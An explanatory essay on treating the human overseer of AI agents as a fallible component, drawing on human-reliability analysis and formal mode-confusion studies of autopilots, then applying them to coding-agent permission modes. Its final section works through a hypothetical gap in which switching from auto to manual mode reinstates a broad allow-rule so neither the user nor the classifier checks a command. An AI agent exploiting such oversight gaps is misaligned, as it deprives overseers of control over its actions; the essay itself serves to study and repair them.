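# Modelling the human overseer as a fallible part of AI oversight

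## What does it mean to treat the overseer as a component that can fail?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they judge it necessary, to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for this kind of oversight of high-risk systems, and many developers already depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The overseer is the person responsible for monitoring the system and stopping or correcting it, and is called a reviewer when judging a single action or answer.

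A coding agent offers a simple case. It uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and it can ask the user to approve a command before running it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions that these prompts are meant to stop. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code project, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

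Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer arrangement, in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The person steps in again after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The person sees fewer prompts than before, and those that remain tend to matter more.

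Treating the overseer as a component that can fail means describing the reviewer roughly as an engineer describes a sensor or a valve: a part that has a defined job and fails some fraction of the time, more often under some conditions than others. Designers of approval prompts often take the reviewer for granted. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, objects that the field treats the reviewer as "a perfect, infinitely-available oracle". Guidance from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, lists the same assumption as a common pitfall in industrial safety, where an operator is expected to always be present, detect the problem and act at once.

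### Input, internal state and output

This way of describing people comes from aviation and nuclear safety. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) recounts that psychologists assigned to speed up fighter pilot training in the Second World War found that well-trained pilots kept making errors with the cockpit controls, and that better controls reduced the errors. In nuclear safety, the approach began with Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories in the US. In the 1960s, Swain and colleagues collected error rates, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons, and by 1975 Swain had applied the method to power plants. In the risk calculations that followed, a step performed by a person has a probability of failure, just as a pump does.

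Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) represents the operator as a box. Inputs reach the senses, are processed internally, and lead to an action. A feedback line runs from the result back to the input, so the operator can notice and correct a wrong action.

A person approving commands sees only what the prompt displays, which limits the errors they can catch, however careful or expert they are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, such as the name of the folder that a command will delete.

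The reviewer's internal state covers what they believe about the agent and the task, how attentive they are, and how tired they are. The same person can answer the same prompt differently at nine in the morning and at six in the evening.

The overseer's output is a verdict: approve, reject, or ask for more information. The verdict counts only if it has an effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the request is only a notification, and the person can no longer control the action.

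The feedback line in Swain and Guttmann's picture fits approvals less well. A plant operator who closes the wrong valve may see a pressure reading move, but a user who approves the upload of an access token may only see the task carry on.

Swain and Guttmann argue that analysts can study and count human failures as they do equipment failures, provided they accept wide margins of uncertainty. They reject the conclusion that a person is like any other component, because people vary far more, both from one another and from moment to moment. They use "error" without implying blame, to mean an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. In well-defined jobs, they trace most errors to the work situation rather than the worker. They call a condition that raises or lowers the chance of error a performance shaping factor. A prompt that cuts off the end of a long command would be an example.

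### Counting what gets through

A reviewer can give the wrong verdict in two ways. A miss is a dangerous action or wrong answer that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action or correct answer that the reviewer stops. The human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Where records exist, Swain and Guttmann calculate it by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for that error. Only dangerous actions are opportunities for a miss, so the miss probability is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, regardless of how many harmless actions the reviewer also sees.

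One more quantity is needed, the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous. Then:

**expected harm let through = number of actions × base rate × miss probability**

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 2 of which are dangerous (a base rate of 0.002), and a person reviews every one. Both dangerous actions would run without the reviewer, so how many run with the reviewer depends on the miss probability.

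| Miss probability | Expected dangerous actions let through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.02 | about 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 99% |

The last column assumes that misses on the two dangerous actions are independent. Both reviewers answer 1,000 prompts per batch, but the first lets through one dangerous action in every 50 batches, while the last lets through almost two per batch and so removes only a tenth of the harm.

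The spread in the table is realistic. Boring gives typical error probabilities for skilled actions of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the reviewer in the first row is about as reliable as a trained operator doing familiar work. The last row is close to Anthropic's measurement, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

False alarms can only occur among the other 998 actions. A reviewer who wrongly stops 1% of them will halt about 10 harmless actions, five times the number of dangerous ones in the batch. Because dangerous actions are so rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for detecting misses, and someone who approves everything unread is right 99.8% of the time. The approval rate is hardly more useful, since a flawless reviewer would approve 998 of the 1,000 actions and a careless one would approve them all.

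Most of those unread approvals fit what Swain and Guttmann call a "no-cost error", one that happens to do no damage. They want managers to treat such an error as a signal to act before a harmful one occurs. An approval log alone will not show these errors, because a harmless command approved unread has the same entry as one approved after careful study.

The formula also simplifies by counting every dangerous action as equally bad. An alternative is to weight each mistake by a penalty, as Turan does in scoring a guard, the software that decides which actions to allow, block or send to a person. The penalty is 50 for letting an action run that should have been blocked, 5 for letting one run that only needed approval, and 1 for bothering the person with a safe action. These are chosen values, and a different ratio would favour a different policy.

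A harder problem is that the formula assumes people agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement between the roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model marked 87 actions as safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Simulated roles are a weak substitute for people, and the set deliberately favoured hard cases, so there would probably be less disagreement about ordinary commands. For borderline actions, though, what counts as a miss depends on whose standard is used. The two dangerous actions in the running example are clear-cut, like the deleted branches and the uploaded token.

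All of this describes run-time approval, where a person judges an action before it takes effect. People also oversee AI by grading a system's answers for training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which can lead to retraining the system. Graders make the same two errors as approvers, but the consequences differ. A miss at run time lets one action through, whereas a miss in grading rewards whatever behaviour produced the wrong answer. If the system then repeats that behaviour, the damage is greater than the number of misses suggests.

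### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A miss probability combines failures with different causes and remedies. The usual way to separate them starts from what the person intended. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter by the psychologist James Reason, describes slips and lapses as cases where the action did not go as planned because of a failure in execution or memory. In a mistake, the action went as planned but the plan was wrong. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) likewise defines a slip as the performance of an unintended action, and treats errors in choosing goals and making decisions separately.

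A reviewer may read a command, see that it will delete shared work and mean to reject it, but press the approve key out of habit because they pressed it for the last forty prompts. This is a slip. Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits taking over in this way, typically when people are doing well-practised tasks in familiar surroundings, as reviewers working through an approval queue often are.

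A lapse is a failure of memory. For example, a reviewer decides to check which database a command points to, takes a phone call, comes back believing the check is done, and approves the command.

As an example of a mistake, suppose that the reviewer does check, but wrongly concludes that the live database is a test copy and approves its deletion. The error is in the reviewer's judgment, not in memory or in carrying out the action. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an agent's work, found failures of this kind. Participants ran tests and looked at the results, but none of their checks yielded the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied considerably.

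The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A reviewer who skims a command and overlooks the dangerous part has made what Reason calls a non-detection. He groups these with slips and lapses, and considers them more likely when people are tired, hurried or not expecting a problem. Norman also counts mode errors as slips. In a mode error, a person misjudges the situation and does something that would have been right in a different one. In his example, typing the word "edit" while a text editor was waiting for commands destroyed the whole manuscript. One could as easily call that a mistake, since the typist pressed the intended keys. HSE would class knowingly approving everything unread to save time as a violation rather than an error, because it is a deliberate and usually well-meant departure from the procedure.

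The distinction matters when choosing a fix. HSE advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, though better design can make them rarer, and that training based on good procedures is the main defence against mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer overlooks the dangerous part of a command 5% of the time, misjudges it 4% of the time after noticing it, and presses the wrong key 1% of the time after judging it correctly. The chance of getting all three steps right is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.903. The miss probability is therefore about 0.097, close to the middle row of the table. A confirmation box that prevented every wrong keypress would reduce it only to 0.088. The box would not stop a reviewer who believes that the live database is a test copy, because they would click "confirm" too.

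### Four kinds of model

No single model handles all of these failures. The oldest way to model confusion about what a machine is doing is the state machine, a list of the settings a system can be in and the events that move it between them. If analysts write a second state machine for what the operator believes about the system, a computer can search for points where the two disagree, a technique called model checking. This can reveal potential mode errors, but a plain state machine doesn't represent how often events occur or how tired the operator is.

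Error probabilities estimate how often a person will err on each task, adjusted for conditions such as time pressure. They can represent slips, lapses and overlooked details. They can also include mistakes in the total, but they don't describe what the person wrongly believed.

Attention models let the probability of a miss change as the reviewer works. Turan's reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. It can represent a reviewer tired by a long session, but not one who makes mistakes while fresh and attentive.

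Belief models represent what a reviewer thinks an AI did, given what the reviewer saw. They can therefore account for wrong verdicts that follow from careful reasoning about partial evidence. For example, a reviewer who sees a tidy final report but none of the error messages behind it may reasonably approve bad work. A belief model alone doesn't account for accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key.

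## How can a computer find gaps between a system and its operator's picture of it?

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. A coding agent's ask-first and automatic settings are modes, but most research on modes is about aircraft cockpits. An operator works from a mental model, a picture of how the system behaves, and experiences an automation surprise when the system does something that doesn't fit this picture. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and gives it an input meant for the first.

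In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg at night meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in a mode where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended far too steeply and crashed, killing 87 people. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) write that heavy workload after a late course correction probably contributed.

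Most mode confusions do far less damage, and pilots report many of them. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a search of NASA's incident reports that found 184 cases, and an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots. In the survey, 73% said they had selected a wrong mode by accident and 61% said the automation still sometimes surprised them. None of these figures is a human error probability, because nobody counted the opportunities for error.

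Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that most of the difficulties arise in unusual situations where time is short, such as an aborted takeoff. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot who aborts at low speed has to disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the throttles forward again. When an instructor asked 20 airline pilots in a simulator how they would abort at 40 knots, 16 left out this step, and one of the other four did not know why it was necessary. Some participants said afterwards that they had been unaware of such gaps in their knowledge, so surveys may understate the problem.

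### The MD-88 that climbed too far

Everett Palmer reported in 1995 on a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The study recorded five deviations from the assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) used one of these as a test case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines whether and how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode the aircraft climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps its airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can separately arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude instead of continuing indefinitely.

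There is also a fourth pitch mode, for levelling off smoothly. When the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude, the autopilot switches to this mode by itself and disarms capture. If the pilot then selects vertical speed or airspeed mode, nothing is left to stop the climb. The simulator flight went as follows:

1. After a missed approach, the crew levelled off at 2,100 feet. Air traffic control then told them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.
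2. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute.
3. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Capture stayed armed.
4. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to levelling off and disarmed capture. The display window that had shown capture as armed went blank, and another window showed the new pitch mode.
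5. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, now without capture.
6. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed altitude hold. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while an altitude warning sounded.

The same turn of the wheel half a second earlier would only have changed the rate of climb, so this was a mode error in Norman's sense. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The display showed the change, but a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to read it.

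### Running the autopilot and the mental model side by side

Rushby applied model checking to this case, with one state machine for the autopilot and another for the pilot's mental model. He accepts that nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, but replies that the method is meant to find bugs in a design, not to prove that there are none. It therefore needs only a plausible mental model, such as one that a training manual would teach.

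Two variables describe the real autopilot: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether capture is armed. The mental model adds one variable, "ideal capture", which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop climbing at the chosen altitude. In this model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot may well know about the levelling-off mode but regards it as a detail of how capture works.

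Rushby left out the actual speeds, altitudes and rates of climb. What remains is a short set of rules:

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on ideal capture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold (three rules) | Pitch mode changes to the one selected | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and disarmed | Switches too |
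| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes levelling off and capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If it was levelling off or capture was armed, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture disarms | Becomes false |

The last ingredient is an invariant, a statement that should hold in every state the system can reach:

**ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is levelling off)**

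The right-hand side is true when the real aircraft is set to stop at the chosen altitude, and the left-hand side is true when the pilot expects it to. Rushby gave the rules and the invariant to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a search tool from Stanford University that tries the rules in every possible order. It took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II computer to find a sequence that breaks the invariant:

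| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? | Aircraft set to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **Yes** | **No** |

This is the captain's sequence without the change to airspeed mode, which turns out not to matter.

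The rules allow some physically impossible sequences, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude before coming near it. This can produce spurious errors, but it cannot hide a real one, because Murφ still tries every physically possible sequence. A bigger limitation is that Rushby does not know whether the rules match the real MD-88 autopilot. Rushby also knew about the incident when choosing the mental model, so finding the same surprise again is a fairly weak test of the method.

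### Repairs that bring new surprises

Rushby's attempt to fix the design was a better test. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had suggested modelling how automation behaves and searching the model for features that lead to mistakes. They had found the MD-88 problem by examining such a model by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold.

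When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a different surprise. Suppose the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold partway through the climb. The original autopilot would have left capture armed, but the repaired one disarms it. The pilot still expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude once the climb resumes, but it won't. Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's own model. They had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but had not reported this effect.

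Rushby then let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it, and Murφ found another surprise. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft starts levelling off, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Capture disarms, but the aircraft still stops at the chosen altitude. Rushby saw no obviously best solution, and for simplicity made the autopilot ignore the capture button while the aircraft was levelling off. Murφ then reported no errors, after exploring 7 states and applying rules 41 times in 0.23 seconds.

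These later discoveries are better evidence for the method than the first, because a careful manual review had not reported them. The clean final result is less convincing, because in Rushby's last version a press that the autopilot ignores also leaves the pilot's expectation unchanged, as if the pilot knew the press had done nothing. Joshi and colleagues list ignored commands as a source of mode confusion, since an operator who gets no sign that the system has rejected a command may think it worked.

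### A forgetful pilot and a light

The simulated pilot so far never forgets anything, so Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. Murφ then found many errors. To fix them, Rushby gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and made the simulated pilot reset the expectation to match the light before every action. The expectation can still be wrong between actions, so Rushby checked it only after the pilot does something, when a wrong expectation matters most. With these changes, Murφ found no errors.

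The light works only because the simulated pilot always looks at it. The same habit would have prevented the surprise in the original design, because the display already showed that capture was no longer armed. A pilot who read it before touching the wheel would have known that the climb would have no limit. But the captain had only a tenth of a second to read it, and Rushby's rules don't model time.

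None of these searches took longer than 0.25 seconds. The example is tiny, with 7 to 14 reachable states in each version of the model, but Rushby notes that engineers who check hardware designs routinely search tens of millions of states.

Rushby suggests other uses for the method. An analyst could turn an instruction manual into a state machine to check whether the manual describes the real system correctly, or test a mental model from one aircraft type against another type to see what pilots need to relearn. The size of the smallest mental model that tracks a system could indicate how demanding the system is.

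### When no mental model would be right

A pilot who knew the MD-88's rules could in principle have predicted what it would do. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) examines an autopilot that pilots could not predict even if they knew its rules. The example comes from Asaf Degani, Michael Heymann and colleagues, and concerns one of the most widely used types of airliner.

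Suppose that the aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode towards 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet, the autopilot switches to its capture mode and begins to level off. At 26,000 feet, the pilot enters a new altitude:

| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | Descends to it and levels off |
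| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered capture mode, here 25,000 feet. If the new altitude is above the stored one, the aircraft flies to the new altitude. If the new altitude is below the stored one, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and the aircraft keeps climbing. The display never shows the stored altitude, and pilots don't know that it exists.

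Rushby tried two mental models. A pilot who has seen only cases like the first three may conclude that the aircraft always goes to the new altitude, but the last case contradicts this. The training manual implied that a new altitude below the aircraft leaves the climb without a limit, which is wrong for 25,500 feet. No compromise between them can work, because the correct prediction depends on a number that the pilot doesn't have. In theory, a pilot could get it by watching for the switch to capture mode and noting the altimeter reading, but Rushby considers this unrealistic in flight.

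A crew experienced the last case in 1989. They were climbing through 26,500 feet toward 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot had already switched to capture mode, so when the first officer entered the new altitude, the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet.

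This result answers the objection about mental models more strongly than Rushby's general reply does, because anyone who relies on that display will sometimes be wrong, whatever they believe about how the system works. Rushby concludes that the design is flawed and suggests adding a light that shows whether the aircraft will level off at the altitude in the window. Degani and Heymann propose a general way to check whether an interface shows everything its user needs, along with an algorithm that generates the interface and the matching part of the user manual.

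### Searching the design without a mental model

Leveson's group instead searches the design for features that tend to confuse people. Bredereke and Lankenau describe six categories in the group's list: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. An indirect mode transition is a change of mode that the operator did not ask for, such as the MD-88's switch to levelling off. Joshi and colleagues point out that these transitions are a natural result of delegating tasks to automation, and that designers cannot remove them all without losing the benefits of automation. A feature that matches the list therefore deserves a closer look, but it is not necessarily a fault.

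Ricky Butler and colleagues applied theorem proving to the problem in 1998. A theorem prover is software that helps a person derive properties of a design by logical steps. Joshi and colleagues built on that work by applying both a theorem prover and a model checker to a representative specification of a flight guidance system, the part of the controls that tells the autopilot how to steer.

They used the tools mainly to explore. They would state something that was probably false, rather than something they believed, and study why the proof failed. For example, they began with 19 known ways for the system to enter its default mode for controlling roll, and tried to prove that there were no others. The failed proof revealed two more. Neither was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not listed every way in.

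The same approach can reveal hidden modes, which change how the system responds without any sign on the display. One switch in the specification turns a pilot's steering cues on and off. Pressing it may also turn off the mode display, depending partly on whether the copilot's cues are on, which the pilot can see only on the copilot's screen. Joshi and colleagues doubt that this would cause much confusion, and use it to illustrate the search.

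The model checker was more automated than the theorem prover, but it gave one counterexample at a time and could handle only a limited number of states. The theorem prover took more skill to use but had no such limit. It also showed that no two combinations of modes in this specification could look identical to the pilot, a property that the model checker's language could not express.

Rushby criticises Butler's approach for allowing only a very simple model of the user. This is fair, and it applies to the later work too. A list of 21 ways into a mode does not show which ones would surprise a pilot, and Joshi and colleagues leave that judgement to pilots, engineers and human factors specialists. Rushby's method produces a specific sequence that would surprise a particular kind of pilot, but someone has to think of that kind of pilot first. The two approaches can miss different problems, so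 a cautious designer would use both.

### A stricter definition

Bredereke and Lankenau complain that, after years of research, it was still unclear what a mode confusion actually is. Their own definition compares the behaviour that the user perceives, P, with the behaviour that the user expects, S. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. The user is safe from surprise if

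**traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)**

The first condition means that nothing happens that the user had ruled out. The second means that the system never fails to provide something the user was entitled to expect. For example, a caller who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised by silence. A failure of either condition is an automation surprise. It counts as a mode confusion if the mismatch remains after the analyst reduces both descriptions to what matters for safety.

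Bredereke and Lankenau compare the system with the mental model in one direction only. Other researchers who used model checking, including Rushby, required the two to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict, because people who know they are unsure what will happen are not surprised by either outcome. The pilot in Rushby's model cannot be unsure in this way, because ideal capture is always either true or false.

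But by their definition, an overseer who expects nothing in particular is never confused, because nothing can surprise them, and such a person would make a poor overseer. Bredereke and Lankenau partly address this by advising designers to make systems as predictable as possible, because keeping track of several possible outcomes can overload the user.

Their definition also separates what happens from what the user perceives, which gives four causes of mode confusion. The user may have wrong knowledge of the system, may leave out something that matters for safety when simplifying that knowledge, may fail to observe an event, or may lose track while applying a correct mental model. In the terms used earlier for human error, wrong knowledge leads to mistakes, inattentive observation to slips, and losing track to lapses.

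They tested the approach on a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles automatically. The mental model came from Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair extensively. While writing down what a user can see, they noticed that the wheelchair might brake for an obstacle behind the user, who would see no reason for it. The automated search then found two problems that were new to them. First, people feel the wheelchair's response after a delay, so they can give a second command before they notice the effect of the first. Second, Lankenau wrongly believed that the steering always returned to straight ahead when the wheelchair stopped. The user can turn the wheels while the wheelchair is stationary, and may need to do so to get around a nearby obstacle.

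After they corrected the model, a search of about 100,000 states found no further confusions. This example is much larger than Rushby's, and the analysis found errors in the beliefs of an expert who had read the wheelchair's source code. But the proof covers only one user, and only while his mental model stays the same. They also corrected the steering problem by changing Lankenau's knowledge rather than the wheelchair, so the next user could make the same mistake.

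### Would fewer mode confusions mean fewer accidents?

According to *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002), Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson doubt that avoiding mode confusions would be enough to reduce the number of crashes. They argue that the underlying problem is a "knowledge gap", in which pilots don't perceive enough to keep track of the mode. People tend to notice signs that confirm the mode they expect and to overlook other signs.

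Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their definition already covers this, because it allows a user's perception to lose information in ways that depend on the mode. They concede that such losses would be hard to describe precisely enough for a computer to use, and recommend fixing perception problems before running the formal check. This reply supports their definition more than their method, because an analyst must already know which signs pilots overlook to predict that a pilot will overlook one.

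The two autopilot cases suggest that Hourizi and Johnson are partly right. On the MD-88, the information was on the display, but the captain had no time to take it in. In the 1989 incident, the crew might have noticed the climb sooner by watching the display more closely, but they could not have learned from it beforehand what the autopilot would do. Redesign would remove surprises like the one in 1989. None of these studies measured whether redesign also reduces accidents.

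Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover operators who have trouble recalling the right mental model or whose attention is overloaded. State machines also leave out how often events occur, so the method cannot distinguish a surprise that would happen on one flight in a million from one that would happen every day. A designer who can fix only some of these surprises needs an estimate of how likely each one is.

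## Where could the supervisor of an AI agent lose track of its mode?

Coding agents have modes too, and a person supervising one can lose track of them in some of the same ways as a pilot. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which actions the agent can take without asking the user. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
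|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, plus common commands such as moving files within the project folder |
| Plan | Reading files, plus commands that the classifier approves, while the agent prepares a proposal |
| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic checks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance (Claude Code refuses the rest) |
| Bypass | Almost everything, with no check |

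Saved rules also affect what runs. A deny-rule blocks matching actions, an ask-rule forces a prompt, and an allow-rule lets actions run without one. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" when prompted about a shell command saves an allow-rule that also covers later sessions in the same project.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what it can access, when it asks for approval, and whether the user or a second AI agent answers. A user can tell Codex never to ask and still confine it to one folder, so "never ask" is not necessarily the least restrictive setting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present review by a second agent as an alternative to the two earlier choices, frequent approvals or full access.

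### Who changes the mode?

In a terminal, Claude Code users change the mode mainly by pressing Shift+Tab, which cycles through the modes. A status bar shows the current one. Some answers to prompts also change the mode. For example, approving a plan ends plan mode and starts either auto mode or manual approval, depending on which "yes" option the user picks.

However, Shift+Tab does not always switch to the next mode. It leaves plan mode while the agent is still planning, but Anthropic warns that it approves the plan once the agent has presented one. Before version 2.1.235, pressing it while typing a comment on a proposed file change also discarded the comment and approved the action for the rest of the session. In both cases, users can easily make what Norman called a mode error.

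Claude Code also makes some changes by itself:

| What Claude Code does | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|
| After repeated blocks, it pauses auto mode and shows a prompt. If the user approves that action, auto mode resumes. | "I'm approving every action now." |
| An administrator turns auto mode off, and running sessions leave it. | "The classifier is still checking." |
| Auto mode is unavailable, so a new session starts in manual mode. | "I can leave it to work." |
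| The user reopens an old conversation, and it starts in a different mode. | "It's as I left it." |

The mode of a reopened conversation depends on how the user opens it. According to Anthropic, continuing the latest conversation from the terminal usually restores its mode. Picking the same conversation from a list usually gives it the mode of a new session, and switching to it from inside another session usually gives it the other session's mode.

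Cursor, another coding tool, had a bug of this kind. Users reported in *Cursor cli*, a thread on its forum, that resumed sessions stayed in a mode for planning or answering questions. A reply traced this to a saved setting that the program failed to reset. The error was at least a safe one, since the agent did less than its users expected.

### A switch that removes the only check

A more dangerous confusion can follow when the user switches modes on purpose. The hypothetical example below applies Rushby's method, which compares a system with its operator's mental model state by state, to Anthropic's published rules.

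A developer who got tired of approving Python commands might have saved the allow-rule `Bash(python *)`, which approves every command that starts with "python" in Bash, the shell where the agent runs commands. Since the agent can write a Python script to do almost anything, including deleting or uploading files, the developer has in practice approved nearly everything.

If this rule stayed in force in auto mode, the classifier would never receive those commands. Anthropic therefore made Claude Code suspend such broad rules when a session enters auto mode and restore them as soon as the user switches to another mode.

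A small state machine needs only the mode and whether a broad rule exists. Leaving out the other modes but counting the fallback separately gives eight states. The table shows who checks the next Python command in each:

| Mode | No broad rule saved | Broad rule saved | Does the user expect a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user | **Nobody** | Yes |
| Auto | The classifier | The classifier | Yes |
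| Auto, paused after repeated blocks | The user | The user | Yes |
| Bypass | Nobody | Nobody | No |

The third row is based on the assumption that the broad rules stay suspended until the session leaves auto mode, because Anthropic describes the fallback as a pause. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* describes a similar design in another coding agent, where the session explicitly stays in auto mode during the fallback.

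The last column is the user's mental model. This user believes manual mode is the strictest, followed by auto mode and then bypass mode. The user has forgotten the Python rule, or may never have known about it, since developers can share permission settings along with a project's code.

This mental model is plausible enough for Rushby's method. Anthropic's table recommends manual mode for "Reviewing every action yourself". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called auto mode "a middle path" between the cautious default of the time and skipping permission checks.

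The invariant is:

**if the user expects a check, then the user or the classifier checks the command**

It works in one direction only, as in Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, because an unexpected extra check is a nuisance rather than a danger. It fails in one of the eight states, and a developer could reach that state as follows:

1. A session starts in auto mode. Claude Code suspends the Python rule.
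2. The agent proposes a Python script that deletes old records from a test database. The classifier checks the command and allows it.
3. The next step involves the live database. The developer wants to approve each command personally and presses Shift+Tab. The status bar changes to "manual mode on", and the Python rule applies again.
4. The agent runs a second Python script. The developer gets no prompt, and the classifier does not check the command.

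The developer switched modes to be more careful, but in doing so removed the only check. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes personally, which makes this switch more likely for those changes.

The trace still matches Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, with a few qualifications. Claude Code normally asks before running a standard delete command on a critical location, such as the user's home folder, even if an allow-rule matches. But this protection covers only particular commands, so a Python script could delete the same files. A matching ask-rule or deny-rule would stop step 4. A sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, might reduce the damage.

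An administrator could cause the same failure without the developer doing anything. If a company turns off auto mode as a precaution, running sessions leave it, and the published rules imply that the sessions' suspended allow-rules then take effect again.

### Testing two repairs

A better display might fix this. Qwen Code lists the suspended rules when a session enters auto mode, but the danger comes when the session leaves it. If Claude Code printed a message at that point, such as "Python commands will now run without asking", a developer who read it after step 3 would no longer expect a check, and the invariant would hold.

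The state machine shows that this repair misses sessions that start in manual mode. The message appears only when a session leaves auto mode, so in these sessions it never appears and the invariant fails from the start. A permanent warning in the status bar would cover both cases, but only for a user who looks at it, as with the light in Rushby's autopilot. Claude Code already lists all saved rules in a separate window, but a user who has forgotten a rule has little reason to open it.

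The other approach is to change the rules so that the classifier also checks commands that an allow-rule lets through in manual mode. The invariant would then hold in every state, with no extra prompts. But the developer in the example wanted to see the command and still wouldn't, so a stricter invariant, that the user sees every command in manual mode, would fail.

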